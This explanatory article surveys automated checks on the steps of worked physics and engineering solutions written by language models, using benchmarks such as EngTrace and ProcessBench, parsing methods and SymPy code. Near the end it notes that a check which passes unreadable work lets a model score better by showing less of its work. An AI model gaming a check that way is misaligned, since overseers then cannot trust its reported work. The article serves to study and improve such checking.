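# Automated checks on the steps of quantitative solutions written by language models

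## What there is to check in a worked solution

When someone gives a language model a problem in physics, engineering or applied mathematics, the model usually writes a worked solution, a series of steps with formulas, values and units that ends in a final answer. A program can check much of this text. It can redo a multiplication, work out whether two formulas are equal, follow the units through an equation, or compare an intermediate temperature with the one in a solution known to be right. People use these checks to compare models, choose between solutions, and train models on their steps.

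The quickest way to grade a worked solution is to check only the final answer. This shows whether the answer is right, but it shows much less about the steps.

### Mixing and heating water

Two streams of water enter a mixer, one of 2.0 kg/s at 80 °C and one of 3.0 kg/s at 20 °C. The mixed stream flows through a heater that delivers 150 kW and leaves through a pipe with an inner diameter of 80 mm. Water has a specific heat of 4.18 kJ/(kg K), and its density in the pipe is 988 kg/m³. How hot is the water at the outlet, and how fast does it flow?

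Assume steady flow, a full pipe and no heat loss to the surroundings.

1. Total mass flow: 2.0 + 3.0 = 5.0 kg/s.
2. Temperature after mixing: (2.0 × 80 + 3.0 × 20) / 5.0 = 220 / 5.0 = 44 °C. This is an energy balance. The specific heat is the same for both streams and cancels.
3. Temperature rise in the heater: 150 / (5.0 × 4.18) = 150 / 20.9 = 7.18 K.
4. Outlet temperature: 44 + 7.18 = 51.18 °C.
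5. Cross-section of the pipe: π × 0.080² / 4 = 0.005027 m².
6. Speed: 5.0 / (988 × 0.005027) = 1.007 m/s, since mass flow equals density times area times speed.

Intermediate quantities are the values obtained on the way to the final answer, such as 5.0 kg/s and 44 °C. A solution known to be right, like this one, can serve as a reference solution for grading others. The reference solution's milestones are the intermediate quantities that a checker looks for in those other solutions.

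### How much a final answer reveals

Suppose a model calculates the temperature after mixing as the plain average of 80 and 20, which gives 50 °C. Its outlet temperature is then 57.18 °C, which is wrong, but its speed is still correct at 1.007 m/s, because the problem supplies the density and step 6 doesn't use the temperature. A grader who checked only the speed would give full marks. Now suppose another model uses a sound method and gets everything else right, but swaps two digits and writes 5.0 × 4.18 = 29.0. It then gets a rise of 5.17 K and an outlet temperature of 49.17 °C, both of which are wrong.

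Solutions that reach a correct final answer contain wrong steps much more often when the problems are harder. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, written by twelve open models, in which experts with doctoral-level training marked the earliest wrong step, if any. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the experts found a wrong step in 3.5% for grade-school problems, 18.8% for MATH (a set of competition problems), and 32.2% and 51.8% for two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. These models are now old. The definition of a wrong step was also broad, covering missing justifications as well as false equations, and the team discarded about 30% of solutions because the experts could not agree.

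A more recent count in physics is lower, and it classifies the errors by their effect on the solution. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Of the 237 solutions, 154 reached the right answer, and 24 of those 154 (16%) contained a reasoning error. Eight of the 24 errors were in an approach that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side claims, and seven were numerical or algebraic errors too small or too remote to change the answer. Only two broke the argument that led to the answer. In one of them, the question was whether a mute on a violin's bridge moves a resonance frequency up or down. The model argued that an amplitude falls and answered "down", which was correct because the frequency also falls.

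A right answer from a strong model is fair evidence that the main argument holds, but poor evidence that every line is true. This matters to anyone who reuses individual lines, such as an engineer who uses the 44 °C from step 2 to size a valve.

A model may also reach an answer without much help from the steps it writes. *Miracle steps* are jumps to a correct result that the preceding reasoning doesn't support. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports an experiment in which models had to give only a final answer, and the correct one was often among their top candidates. This was especially common for problems whose written solutions had contained a miracle step. Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain this, because one of the two test sets has integer answers from 0 to 999 and the other asks for answers such as formulas and intervals.

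### EngTrace

*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed figures for engineering. Its benchmark, a standard set of test problems called EngTrace, consists of 150 templates, 30 each for chemical, electrical, civil, industrial and mechanical engineering. Each template is a short Python program that draws physically plausible values, computes every quantity, and writes both the question and the full reference solution, so the benchmark holds the exact value of each milestone.

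An error in a template would recur in every problem it generates, so three language models first screened the templates and, after revisions, passed 147 of them. Three human experts per branch then solved one problem from each template by hand before seeing the reference solution. They rejected 15 of the 147 by majority, and they also rejected every defective template the team had mixed in to test them. After six rounds of revision and review, the experts in each branch had unanimously approved all of its templates, 150 in total.

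Gull and colleagues gave eleven models 15 problems from each template, 2,250 in all. The table shows the five models with the best final answers and the two with the worst. The third column gives the share of correct answers in which a program found at least one displayed calculation whose result does not follow from its numbers.

| Model | Final-answer accuracy | Correct answers with a flagged calculation | Calculations the program could read, per solution |
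|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.988 | 0.6% | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.987 | 14.3% | 5.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.980 | 0.7% | 2.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.972 | 1.9% | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.969 | 7.5% | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 0.899 | 23.2% | 10.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.808 | 14.7% | 3.8 |

Among the top five models, only three of the ten pairs differ in final-answer accuracy by more than chance would explain, but the models differ greatly in how often their written calculations are wrong. Part of this difference arises because a model that shows more arithmetic has more chances to make an error the checker can detect. But showing 5.3 calculations rather than 3.3 can hardly account for an error rate of 14.3% rather than 0.6%.

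The benchmark also shows that a solution with a wrong answer can contain much correct work. When the four lowest-scoring models answered incorrectly, their solutions still stated 46% to 59% of the milestones, while chance matches would account for at most 17.5%. Up to a quarter of these solutions contained every milestone.

Three experts then read each of 137 wrong answers from four models. In 87 cases, a majority of the experts identified a calculation slip, meaning a numerical or algebraic mistake in applying the right method. The main alternative was a conceptual error, such as a wrong law, formula or assumption. Conceptual errors made up about 8% of the experts' judgments on easy problems and a third on harder ones. Grading only the final answer gives all of these solutions zero.

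### Kinds of check

It helps to sort the available checks by whether they need a reference solution or only the problem and the solution under test, and by whether they follow fixed rules or rely on a trained model's judgement.

| | Without a reference solution | With a reference solution |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Recomputing displayed arithmetic; comparing successive formulas; units and dimensions; conservation relations and physical limits | Matching the final answer; comparing a formula with the reference formula; matching milestones |
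| Judged or learned | A language model that reads the steps; a process reward model | A language model that reads the steps beside the reference answer or solution |

A reference solution makes some errors easy to find. A program that recomputes (80 + 20) / 2 = 50 finds no error, but comparing the result with the reference value of 44 °C reveals the mistake. However, someone must already have solved the problem, which is normal for a benchmark but rare for a new design calculation. A correct solution may also take another route and never state some of the milestones. References can also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 of the Humanity's Last Exam questions and judged the supplied answer incorrect or physically defective in 16.

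A deterministic check applies fixed rules, involves no language model and gives the same verdict each time. But it can test only what its rules can parse, so it leaves a sentence such as "heat losses are negligible here" unchecked.

A language-model judge is a language model instructed to grade another model's solution or steps. It can assess any sentence, but its assessment may be wrong. Giving the judge the reference answer raises its scores, partly because it can compare final answers instead of checking the steps. Yeadon and colleagues tested eight judges with and without the right answer. With it, the judges flagged 30 percentage points more of the solutions that had ended in a wrong answer, but showed no sign of improvement on solutions with a right answer and a faulty step. The team then told seven of the judges that the wrong answers were known to be correct. Those judges flagged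 66 percentage points fewer of the wrong-answer solutions than they had with the true reference, and far fewer than with no reference. A judge with a reference is therefore largely comparing answers, so anyone who reports its accuracy on steps should also report a run without the reference.

A process reward model is trained to score each step of a solution. Some learn from steps that people have labelled. Others learn from automatic labels. To produce these, a program has a language model continue from a given step many times and records how often it reaches the right final answer. This method assumes that good steps lead to right answers and bad ones do not, but the ProcessBench counts undermine that assumption.

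Zheng and colleagues compared both types with ordinary language models acting as judges. They scored each system out of 100, using the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on clean ones. Math-Shepherd, a process reward model trained on automatic labels, averaged 31.5. A process reward model that the team trained on human labels averaged 56.5, and the best judge, OpenAI's o1-mini, averaged 87.9. These systems all date from 2024 or earlier, so the gap between the training methods is of more lasting interest than the scores.

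A check can be measured by its precision, the share of its flags that are real errors, and its recall, the share of real errors that it flags. In EngTrace, an expert confirmed 171 of 189 flags from the arithmetic program, a precision of 0.905. But on a separate set of solutions with expert labels, that program and a language-model judge together found only 36% of the wrong steps behind correct answers. Flags from checks like these are therefore worth investigating, but a lack of flags is only weak evidence that the steps are correct.

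Recall alone can be just as misleading. One judge that Yeadon and colleagues tested had a recall of 0.97, the highest of the eight without a reference answer, because it flagged nearly everything, including 92% of the clean solutions.

### Valid steps and suitable steps

A step is internally valid if it follows from what the solution has already stated. It suits the problem if its law, assumptions and values fit the situation the problem describes. The plain average of 80 and 20 is 50, and the units agree, but the step is wrong for this problem because the two streams are not of equal size.

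A step can also be valid but use a wrong value from an earlier step. After the slip 5.0 × 4.18 = 29.0, the addition in the line 44 + 5.17 = 49.17 °C is correct, but the 5.17 is wrong. Zheng and colleagues considered the correctness of such steps ambiguous, so they asked their experts to identify only the earliest error. A program that recomputes each line flags only the slip, while one that compares values with a reference also flags the temperature rise and the outlet temperature, so their counts of flagged steps can't be compared directly.

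Most deterministic, reference-free checks test only internal validity. Checks that use conservation relations can test more than that. For example, an energy balance over the mixer rules out 50 °C, provided that whoever set up the check chose the right balance.

### Proof assistants

Mathematics has a much stronger form of checking, the proof assistant, which is a program that verifies a proof line by line once someone has written it in a formal language. The best known in AI research is Lean, and language models now write long proofs in it. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) notes that Anthropic released a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. Lean does not, however, settle whether worked solutions in physics and engineering are correct.

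The difficulty in checking the mixing step with Lean is stating the problem as a theorem, because the physical law enters as an assumption. Given that 2.0 × 80 + 3.0 × 20 = 5.0 × T, Lean will confirm a proof that T = 44, but it will also confirm that T = 50 if the assumption is wrongly written as T = (80 + 20) / 2. A proof assistant checks only the first of three things that Krippendorf and colleagues distinguish: whether a proof establishes the formal statement, whether that statement expresses the intended physics, and whether the assumptions fit the system in question.

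Existing collections of formal physics problems rely on people to write and check the formal statements. *Lean4Physics* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turned 200 textbook and competition problems into Lean theorems, with the relevant laws and conditions written into each statement. One expert wrote each statement and at least two checked it. The best model at the time proved 39.5% of the theorems with a purpose-built library of units and physical theorems, and 7.5% without it. Newer models may do better, but the need for expert labour and the shortage of shared definitions are harder to overcome. Physics has no library as large as Mathlib, the Lean mathematics library, which has about 289,000 theorems.

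Formal checking can find mistakes in physics. One project showed that a stability condition in a widely cited 2006 particle physics paper missed some edge cases. That condition was a mathematical claim with its definitions already in place, whereas a typical engineering problem is stated in prose. In *Physics Supernova*, Qiu, Shi and colleagues (2025) described a system that solved olympiad physics problems at gold-medal level, but noted that there was no reliable automatic way to verify the translation of such prose into formulas. A year later, Krippendorf and colleagues still found AI weaker at choosing definitions than at writing proofs, and they left experts to judge whether a formula fit the physical situation.

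## Turning written steps into statements a program can test

Proof assistants need someone to translate prose into formal statements, and simpler checks need a simpler form of that translation. Before a program can recompute a temperature rise, it must find the calculation in the text, parse the notation, and identify which quantity each symbol stands for. A misreading can cause a false alarm or hide an error, even if the check itself is good.

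### From a sentence to a record

Suppose a model writes step 3 of the water problem as follows. The formula is in LaTeX, the markup language that models usually use for mathematics.

```
**Step 3:** The heater raises the temperature by
$\Delta T = \frac{\dot{Q}}{\dot{m} c_p} = \frac{150}{5.0 \times 4.18} = 7.18$ K.
```

The conversion has five stages.

1. Split the text into steps. Here the program can cut at the label "Step 3:". Without labels it has to rely on line breaks or sentences, and a cut in the wrong place can separate a result from the numbers behind it.
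2. Find the formulas and numbers. Dollar signs enclose this formula, but the unit K stands outside them. The program must also ignore the 3 in "Step 3", which is not a quantity.
3. Parse the LaTeX. The fraction command becomes a division with brackets around the whole denominator, and the equals signs divide the line into four expressions that should all have the same value.
4. Attach units. Only 7.18 has one in this line. The units of 150, 5.0 and 4.18 come from the problem and from step 1.
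5. Build a symbol table, which lists what each symbol means and where its value comes from.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q̇ | Heat delivered by the heater | 150 kW | Problem |
| ṁ | Total mass flow | 5.0 kg/s | Step 1 |
| c_p | Specific heat of water | 4.18 kJ/(kg K) | Problem |
| ΔT | Temperature rise in the heater | 7.18 K | Step 3 |

The program can now write a record of the step:

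```
{
  "step": 3,
  "source_text": "The heater raises the temperature by ... K.",
  "quantity": "dT",
  "formula": "Q / (m * cp)",
  "inputs": {"Q": "150 kW", "m": "5.0 kg/s", "cp": "4.18 kJ/(kg K)"},
  "calculation": "150 / (5.0 * 4.18)",
  "result": "7.18 K"
}
```

A program can test the record by recomputing the division, substituting the inputs into the formula, or checking whether the units combine to kelvin.

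The record should keep the full source text (shortened here) so that a person can compare the two. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) sets a stricter rule for an AI agent that checks proofs. Every sentence with mathematical content must appear word for word in the file of at least one step, which prevents claims from disappearing when the agent splits the text.

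### Making the solver write in a fixed format

Parsing is easiest when the solver writes the records. In *Neuro-symbolic PRM*, Zi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a model write its solutions as typed traces. A typed trace starts with the given variables, each with a name, a value and a unit. Every step then names an operation from a fixed list and lists the earlier variables it uses as inputs, along with its outputs and their units. The final answer has the same form as the given variables.

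The list contains 128 calculations, from addition to the ideal gas law, and 15 logical operations, such as substituting one equation into another. A schema, a machine-readable description of the permitted fields, lets a program reject any trace that breaks the format, and the model then tries again. The pointers remove most of the ambiguity about symbols, because a solver has to point to one particular mass or mass flow instead of just writing "m".

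A separate small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, extracts the given variables from the problem text. It captured all of them correctly in 95.2% of cases, so in about one problem in twenty the trace starts from wrong or incomplete values. If this model recorded the pipe's 80 mm diameter as its radius, the later steps could all pass while using the wrong number.

A strict format can also make a model reason worse on hard problems. When repeated attempts fail, the system of Zi and colleagues lets the model solve the problem in ordinary prose and then prompts for a translation into the format. If the translation fails too, the system keeps the solution as unverified and ranks it below any verified one.

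Zi and colleagues also compared typed traces with ordinary Python code on 100 competition problems that needed more than four steps. With Python, the model solved 67%, and in 21% of cases code with flawed logic ran without an error message. The figures for the typed-trace system were 78% and 5%. But that system also used a process reward model to choose between steps, so the comparison does not show how much the format itself helped. In a separate test, adding the format alone brought a negligible gain.

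Other teams have used formats closer to code or closer to prose. The solver in *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) sketches a strategy in words and then does all its reasoning in code, and 99.2% of its answers came from the output of that code. For EngTrace, Gull and colleagues asked only for headings: the given values, the quantity to find, the equations, a solution with numbered steps, and the final answer. These headings make a solution easy to split, but its formulas can still be in any notation. None of these formats helps with a solution that someone has already written in another form.

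### Parsing free text by rules

Rules work on existing text, need almost no computing power, and interpret the same text the same way every time. The arithmetic program in EngTrace looks for numerical expressions joined by equals signs and skips any part that contains symbols. It evaluates the numbers with SymPy, a computer algebra system (software that manipulates formulas exactly). In step 3, it would read 150 / (5.0 × 4.18) = 7.18 and skip the formula with Q̇.

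Many misreadings come from omitted multiplication signs. SymPy reads "2x" as 2 times x only if the user switches on a rule for implied multiplication. Another optional rule splits "xyz" into x times y times z but keeps the names of Greek letters, such as "theta", whole. Splitting suits school algebra, but in an engineering solution it would turn "cp", the specific heat, into c times p.

Missing brackets cause similar trouble. A solver may type 150 / 5.0 × 4.18 but mean 150 / (5.0 × 4.18). A program that works from left to right gets 125.4 instead of 7.18 and reports an arithmetic error, although the solver calculated correctly and only the notation is wrong.

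Single letters are often ambiguous. An "m" can be a mass, a metre or the prefix milli, and an "h" can be an enthalpy, a height or an hour. A letter can also change its meaning within one solution, for example if ṁ is the flow rate of the hot stream (2.0 kg/s) in step 1 and the total flow rate (5.0 kg/s) in step 3. A symbol table with one entry per letter would then wrongly supply 2.0 kg/s in step 3.

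Vectors cause another problem when the solver writes a power of ten only once. In (1.2, 3.4) × 10³, the factor applies to both components, but a simple rule applies it only to the second, leaving the first as 1.2. Gull and colleagues had experts review final answers that their program had marked as partly correct. In 18 of 36 readings, the experts considered the answer fully correct. Eight of those 18 involved either a vector of this kind or a note about units that the program had mistaken for a yes-or-no answer.

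Programs that compare final answers have to parse the same notation, and they often fail for trivial reasons. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) mentions a checker that lost the exponent when it read a². *TinyV* (2025) lists differences in spacing, such as "2 x" and "2x", among the reasons checkers reject correct answers. In *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of one checker's failures on input it should have handled. It therefore makes sense to clean up spacing and punctuation before writing parser rules for rare notation.

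### Having a second model translate the steps

A language model can translate steps into code even when no rule anticipates their wording. For example, it can write a line of code for "dividing the heater power by what the water can absorb per degree gives about seven degrees". But the code may run without errors and still differ in meaning from the original step.

The best evidence on translating written steps into testable statements comes from mathematics, where researchers have models translate proofs into Lean. In *ProofFlow* (2025), translation errors by the model were the main source of failure, making up 32% to 47% of all outcomes depending on the set-up. Most of the failed translations had valid syntax but the wrong meaning. Lines of arithmetic should be easier to translate than proofs, so these rates probably overstate the problem for engineering solutions.

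Translation can also lose context that a step depends on. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) describes a hand check of 108 translated steps from proofs about computer programs. The translator occasionally left out a condition from earlier in the proof, such as a bound on a variable, which can make a correct step look wrong.

A translator that silently corrects the solution is more troublesome for a checker. Suppose the solver swaps two digits in step 3 and writes a temperature rise of 7.81 K instead of 7.18 K. The translator may infer the intended calculation and record 7.18 K, and the arithmetic check then passes a step that contains an error. Silent correction occurred in *LeanSide* (2026), a system that helps students write proofs. Students sometimes forgot to transpose a matrix, and the translating model added the transpose. The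 system also translated each verified statement back into words, and on 11 occasions students found their own mistake because those words differed from what they had written.

A program can require every number in the record to occur in the source text, which would catch the 7.18 in this example. It would not catch a repaired formula, so someone should also compare a sample of the records with their sources, including records of steps that passed. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) has a model compare each alarm with the original solution and dismiss those that arose from the rewriting. A silent repair raises no alarm, so the same prompt also has the model look for errors in the original that the alarms do not cover.

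If you control the solver, a light format with numbered steps and explicit units is usually worth using. For existing text, it makes sense to extract the displayed arithmetic with rules first and use a translator only for the rest, which limits the errors the translator can introduce.

### Two readings in ThermoQA

Some systems use both text patterns and a language model to extract values from responses. Düzkar (2026), in *THERMOQA*, tested six language models on 293 thermodynamics problems and asked them to report results in the form "symbol = value unit". The first pass uses text patterns to search each response and keeps the last match for each quantity. In the second pass, GPT-4.1 mini reads the whole response, including any reasoning the provider makes available, and lists the final values. If the two passes give different values, the program compares both with the reference value and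 keeps whichever is correct.

This favours the model under test. Suppose a solution to the water problem includes a rejected outlet temperature of 51.18 °C and ends with 57.18 °C. The patterns find 57.18, the last value. If GPT-4.1 mini returns 51.18 by mistake, the program keeps that reading because it matches the reference, and the wrong solution passes. The program also discards many misreadings that would make a correct solution fail.

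Düzkar chose this method so that the benchmark would test knowledge of thermodynamics and not formatting. The second pass raised scores by 1% to 3% compared with the patterns alone. Much of this gain may be correct answers that the patterns had missed, but the figure does not separate them from lucky misreadings. It would be fairer to decide how to read each answer before comparing it with the reference. The program would use the value if both passes agreed on it; otherwise, a person would decide or the value would stay unchecked.

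The first pass also guesses the units of values from their size. It treats an enthalpy above 10,000 as joules per kilogram and divides it by 1,000, and it treats an efficiency above 1 as a percentage. This allows correct values in unexpected units to be accepted, but it can also hide mistakes. For example, if a solution gave an enthalpy as 2,943,120 kJ/kg, the first pass would change it to 2,943.12 kJ/kg and miss the error.

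### Coverage

Coverage is the share of a solution that a check has tested. Steps that the program fails to parse go unchecked, so a result is hard to interpret without a coverage figure.

The typed format used by Zi and colleagues could express 94.2% of the steps in reference solutions. The rest needed explanations in words, such as why friction is negligible. Coverage varied by subject, with the checking program abstaining on 4.2% of operations in algebra and calculus, 26.1% in problems from the 2024 AIME (a US mathematics competition), and 38.5% in geometry.

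For free text, researchers more often count the calculations that a program could read. In EngTrace, the averages ranged from about three to ten per solution. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) reports about three to five for a simpler parser that looks for two numbers, an operation and a result. Looser patterns found about 15% more expressions. These counts do not show how much the program missed, because they leave out the total number of calculations in each solution.

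Some steps are missing from the text, so even a complete record of the written steps may cover only part of the reasoning. One EngTrace problem asks for the vorticity of a flow, a measure of its local rotation, at a given point. The reference solution calculates two derivatives at that point, −1.3 and 2.6, and subtracts the first from the second to get 3.9. One model simplified the formula to 3x and calculated 3 × 1.3 = 3.9 directly. Its solution is correct, but no parser can find the two derivatives in it.

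### Passed, failed and not checked

A checker should give each step one of three verdicts: passed, failed or not checked. Many programs have only the first two, so they must count unchecked steps as passed or failed.

An example from Gull and colleagues shows how much the score can depend on how unread steps are counted. Qwen3-235B-2507 calculated the viscosity of a gas in nine steps, and the program could read three of the calculations. In one of them, the model divided 2.1155 × 10⁻⁵ by 3.128 × 10⁻¹⁹ and wrote 6.762 × 10⁻⁵, but the correct result is about 6.763 × 10¹³. If each step is marked as passed, failed or not checked, one step failed, at most two passed, and at least six were not checked. Eight of the nine steps pass if unread steps count as passed, but at most two pass if unread steps count as failed.

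A program that fails any work it cannot read penalises unusual notation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic checkers, describes an audit of 226,000 answers that a checker had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct. Differences in language, formatting or notation were the most common cause of these errors. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three rule-based checkers and found that nearly every answer they accepted was right. However, they accepted only 78% of the correct answers on a hard set of problems and fewer than 60% in general science. They also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which can solve problems with more complicated answers.

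It also becomes difficult to say what a model did wrong. Düzkar found that the most common fault in ThermoQA was a missing value rather than an incorrect one. Some models may have skipped the step, while others may have written the value in a form that neither pass recognised. These cases need different remedies, but a single "failed" verdict does not distinguish them.

If a check passes work it cannot read, a model can improve its result by showing less of its work. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, the arithmetic check accepts any solution in which it can read no calculations. It also accepts solutions in which at least 80% of the readable calculations are right, so a solution with one wrong calculation in five passes. The paper defends this choice as a way to avoid rejecting good solutions. But a solution that shows no arithmetic then gets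 the same verdict as one whose arithmetic is all correct.

Recording why a step was not checked can show which part of the system to improve. *FaithformBench* (2026) distinguishes steps that the system could not translate into valid Lean from steps that it translated but could neither prove nor refute. A better parser may help with the first kind, but the second needs a better prover. People can also check steps that the program cannot. When Gull and colleagues tested their reference solutions, the program could not read six kinds of line in four templates, so the team checked those lines by hand.

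Published results should include coverage and the parser's exact version and settings, as *Where the Verifier Fails* recommends. In that paper's tests, two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of cases. *Checking the Checkers* reports that changing only the method of extracting answers can shift a model's score on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.

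## Checking arithmetic and algebra

The arithmetic check redoes each calculation it can read, using the numbers displayed in the step, so it needs no reference solution or knowledge of the problem. Formulas need a different test because two correct solvers may write the same relation in different ways.

### Recomputing a calculation

For the line 150 / 20.9 = 7.18, the check works as follows.

1. Evaluate the left side from its displayed numbers, which gives 7.17703.
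2. Count the decimal places in the displayed result. The result 7.18 has two.
3. Round the computed value to that many places and compare. Here 7.17703 rounds to 7.18, so the line passes.

Gull and colleagues use this rule in EngTrace. Their example is 0.92979 to the power 2/3, which is 0.95263 to five decimal places. The check accepts 0.9526 and flags 0.95300. By the same rule, it would accept 0.953, which is correctly rounded to three places, so 0.95300 is wrong only because of the two extra zeros.

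A few lines of Python are enough for the comparison:

```
from decimal import Decimal

def correct_rounding(recomputed, displayed):
    shown = Decimal(displayed)
    half_unit = Decimal(10) ** shown.as_tuple().exponent / 2
    return abs(Decimal(recomputed) - shown) <= half_unit

correct_rounding("7.17703", "7.18")     # True
correct_rounding("0.95263", "0.95300")  # False
```

The displayed result must be passed to this function as text, because converting it to a number would drop any final zeros after the decimal point. Whole numbers that end in zeros are ambiguous, since the zeros may come from rounding. A solver who rounds 1,487 to 1,500 has made no mistake, but the function treats 1,500 as accurate to the last digit and rejects it.

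Rounded intermediate quantities can also cause false alarms. Suppose a solver writes the cross-section of the pipe as 0.00503 m², carries more digits through the calculation, and gets the correct speed of 1.007 m/s. Recomputing 5.0 / (988 × 0.00503) gives 1.006, so the simple rule flags a correct step. But 0.00503 could have been rounded from any value between 0.005025 and 0.005035, which allows speeds from 1.005 to 1.007 m/s. The EngTrace check therefore does not require a result to match the recomputed value more closely than its operands can determine.

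A check with such an allowance should apply it only to values that the solver has rounded, and treat the data in the problem as exact. If the check also treated the flow of 5.0 kg/s as rounded, it would accept any speed from about 0.995 to 1.017 m/s and miss many small errors.

### A slip that the final answer hides

The first planted error in the water problem is a calculation slip in step 3. The solver uses the right formula but writes 150 / 20.9 = 7.71. Step 4 then adds 7.71 to 44 and gives an outlet temperature of 51.71 °C instead of 51.18 °C.

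The final answer is only 1.0% too high, so a grader with a 2% tolerance accepts it. The arithmetic check recomputes 7.18 and rejects step 3. It passes step 4 because the addition is correct, so it flags only the step where the error arose.

The slip overstates the temperature rise by 7.4%, but the relative error in the outlet temperature is smaller because that temperature includes the 44 °C from the mixer. EngTrace allows final answers to differ by 0.2%, so it would reject 51.71 °C. If the question asked for kelvin, the same tolerance would accept the error, because 324.86 K differs from the correct 324.33 K by only 0.16%.

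### How far to trust the flags

An expert confirmed 171 of 189 flags from the EngTrace check. To find out what the check misses, Gull and colleagues collected 300 solutions from five other models and had three experts label every step of each one. In the solutions with correct answers, the experts found 178 wrong steps, 175 of which were calculation slips.

The team then compared several rules for accepting a displayed result. The table gives each rule's precision and recall on wrong steps in solutions that reached correct answers.

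| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rounding, with the allowances used in EngTrace | 0.817 | 0.427 |
| Correct rounding, judged by the displayed digits alone | 0.581 | 0.646 |
| Within 0.1% of the recomputed value | 0.345 | 0.107 |
| Within 1% of the recomputed value | 0.171 | 0.039 |

The allowances for rounded operands remove many false alarms, but they also make the check miss real errors. Even without them, the check misses about a third of the wrong steps, probably largely because it cannot parse every calculation. The 36% recall mentioned earlier, for this check and a language-model judge together, is lower because it uses an earlier set of arithmetic flags.

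The two percentage rules find very little, so most slips in solutions with correct answers are smaller than 0.1%. A larger slip would usually have made the answer wrong. Many flags therefore concern differences too small to matter to an engineer. A model with a high flag rate is careless in its written arithmetic, but its numbers may still be usable.

Precision falls as the tolerance grows, probably because large discrepancies often come from misreadings, such as the missing brackets that turned 7.18 into 125.4 in an earlier example. So it helps to report the size of each discrepancy along with the flag, and to compare the largest ones with the source text first.

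Flag rates from different models are not equally reliable. The expert confirmed 19 of 20 flags for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 12 of 19 for GLM-5.3-Flash. Flag rates also depend on a model's settings. On a subset of the problems, the share of GPT-5.4's correct answers that were flagged fell from 11.7% to 2.7% when the team turned on reasoning, which lets the model work on the problem before writing its solution.

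Running the check on error-free solutions is a simple way to find bugs in it. In the EngTrace reference solutions, the program read 6,875 calculations and flagged none. The check must pass this test, but the test is easy because those solutions all come from templates with tidy notation.

### Comparing two expressions

The arithmetic check skips anything with symbols in it. Formulas need an equivalence check, which tests whether two expressions are equivalent. For example, suppose two streams with flows m₁ and m₂ and temperatures T₁ and T₂ are mixed. One solver might write the final temperature as (m₁T₁ + m₂T₂) / (m₁ + m₂), while another starts from the colder stream and writes T₂ + m₁(T₁ − T₂) / (m₁ + m₂).

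One method is to subtract one formula from the other and have a computer algebra system simplify the difference:

```
from sympy import symbols, simplify

m1, m2 = symbols("m1 m2", positive=True)
T1, T2 = symbols("T1 T2", real=True)
a = (m1*T1 + m2*T2) / (m1 + m2)
b = T2 + m1*(T1 - T2) / (m1 + m2)
simplify(a - b)   # 0
```

A result of 0 means that the formulas are equal wherever both are defined. Any other result may mean that they differ, or only that SymPy did not find the right simplification. The declarations in the first lines matter because SymPy reduces √(x²) to x only if they rule out negative values of x. Flows are positive here, but a temperature in degrees Celsius may be negative.

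The other method is to put random numbers into both formulas. With m₁ = 3, m₂ = 7, T₁ = 11 and T₂ = 5, both give 6.8. The plain average (T₁ + T₂) / 2 gives 8, so it is a different formula. Agreement on one set of numbers doesn't prove that two formulas are the same, because if the program happens to draw m₁ = m₂, the plain average also gives the right temperature.

The Schwartz-Zippel lemma limits the chance that a nonzero polynomial evaluates to zero at a random point. If the polynomial has total degree d (the largest sum of exponents in any term) and a program draws each variable independently and uniformly from a set of N numbers, that chance is at most d / N.

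To apply the lemma here, set the correct formula equal to the plain average, multiply out the denominators and move everything to one side. What remains is

(m₁ − m₂)(T₁ − T₂).

Its degree is 2, so if the program draws whole numbers from 1 to 100, the chance of a false match is at most 2/100, or 2%, by the lemma. The exact chance is 1.99%, because the product is zero only if the two flows or the two temperatures are equal. With three independent draws, the limit falls to 0.02³, or eight in a million.

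The lemma assumes exact arithmetic. Computers normally round decimal numbers, so a practical check needs a small tolerance, and it will pass formulas that differ by less than this tolerance.

Gull and colleagues evaluate answers at sample points for five templates whose answers are formulas. The program accepts a formula if, at every point, it agrees with the reference to within half a unit in the last digit of the reference's decimals. Experts graded 264 of these verdicts and found that the program had accepted no wrong formulas and 99% of the right ones. However, the team had also used these grades to settle the rule. On 30 further readings, the program again accepted no wrong formulas, but only 84% of the right ones.

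### Why no program can settle every case

A program can always check whether two polynomials are equal by multiplying them out and comparing the terms. Physics formulas also contain sines, exponentials and absolute values. In 1968 the mathematician Daniel Richardson proved that no algorithm can always determine whether two such expressions are equal for every value of their variable. His theorem covers expressions in one variable that combine rational numbers, π and ln 2 using addition, subtraction, multiplication and the sine, exponential and absolute value functions.

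No algorithm can determine for every formula whether it equals zero, and the sine function is a large part of the reason. Since sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number, a formula with sines can encode a question about whole numbers, such as whether a certain equation has a whole-number solution. A general test for zero would answer all such questions, which mathematicians have proved no algorithm can do.

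The theorem rules out a method that works for every expression, but SymPy can simplify most typical engineering formulas, and substituting random values usually exposes a difference quickly. A program should therefore try simplification first and then random values. If both are inconclusive, it should report the step as "not checked".

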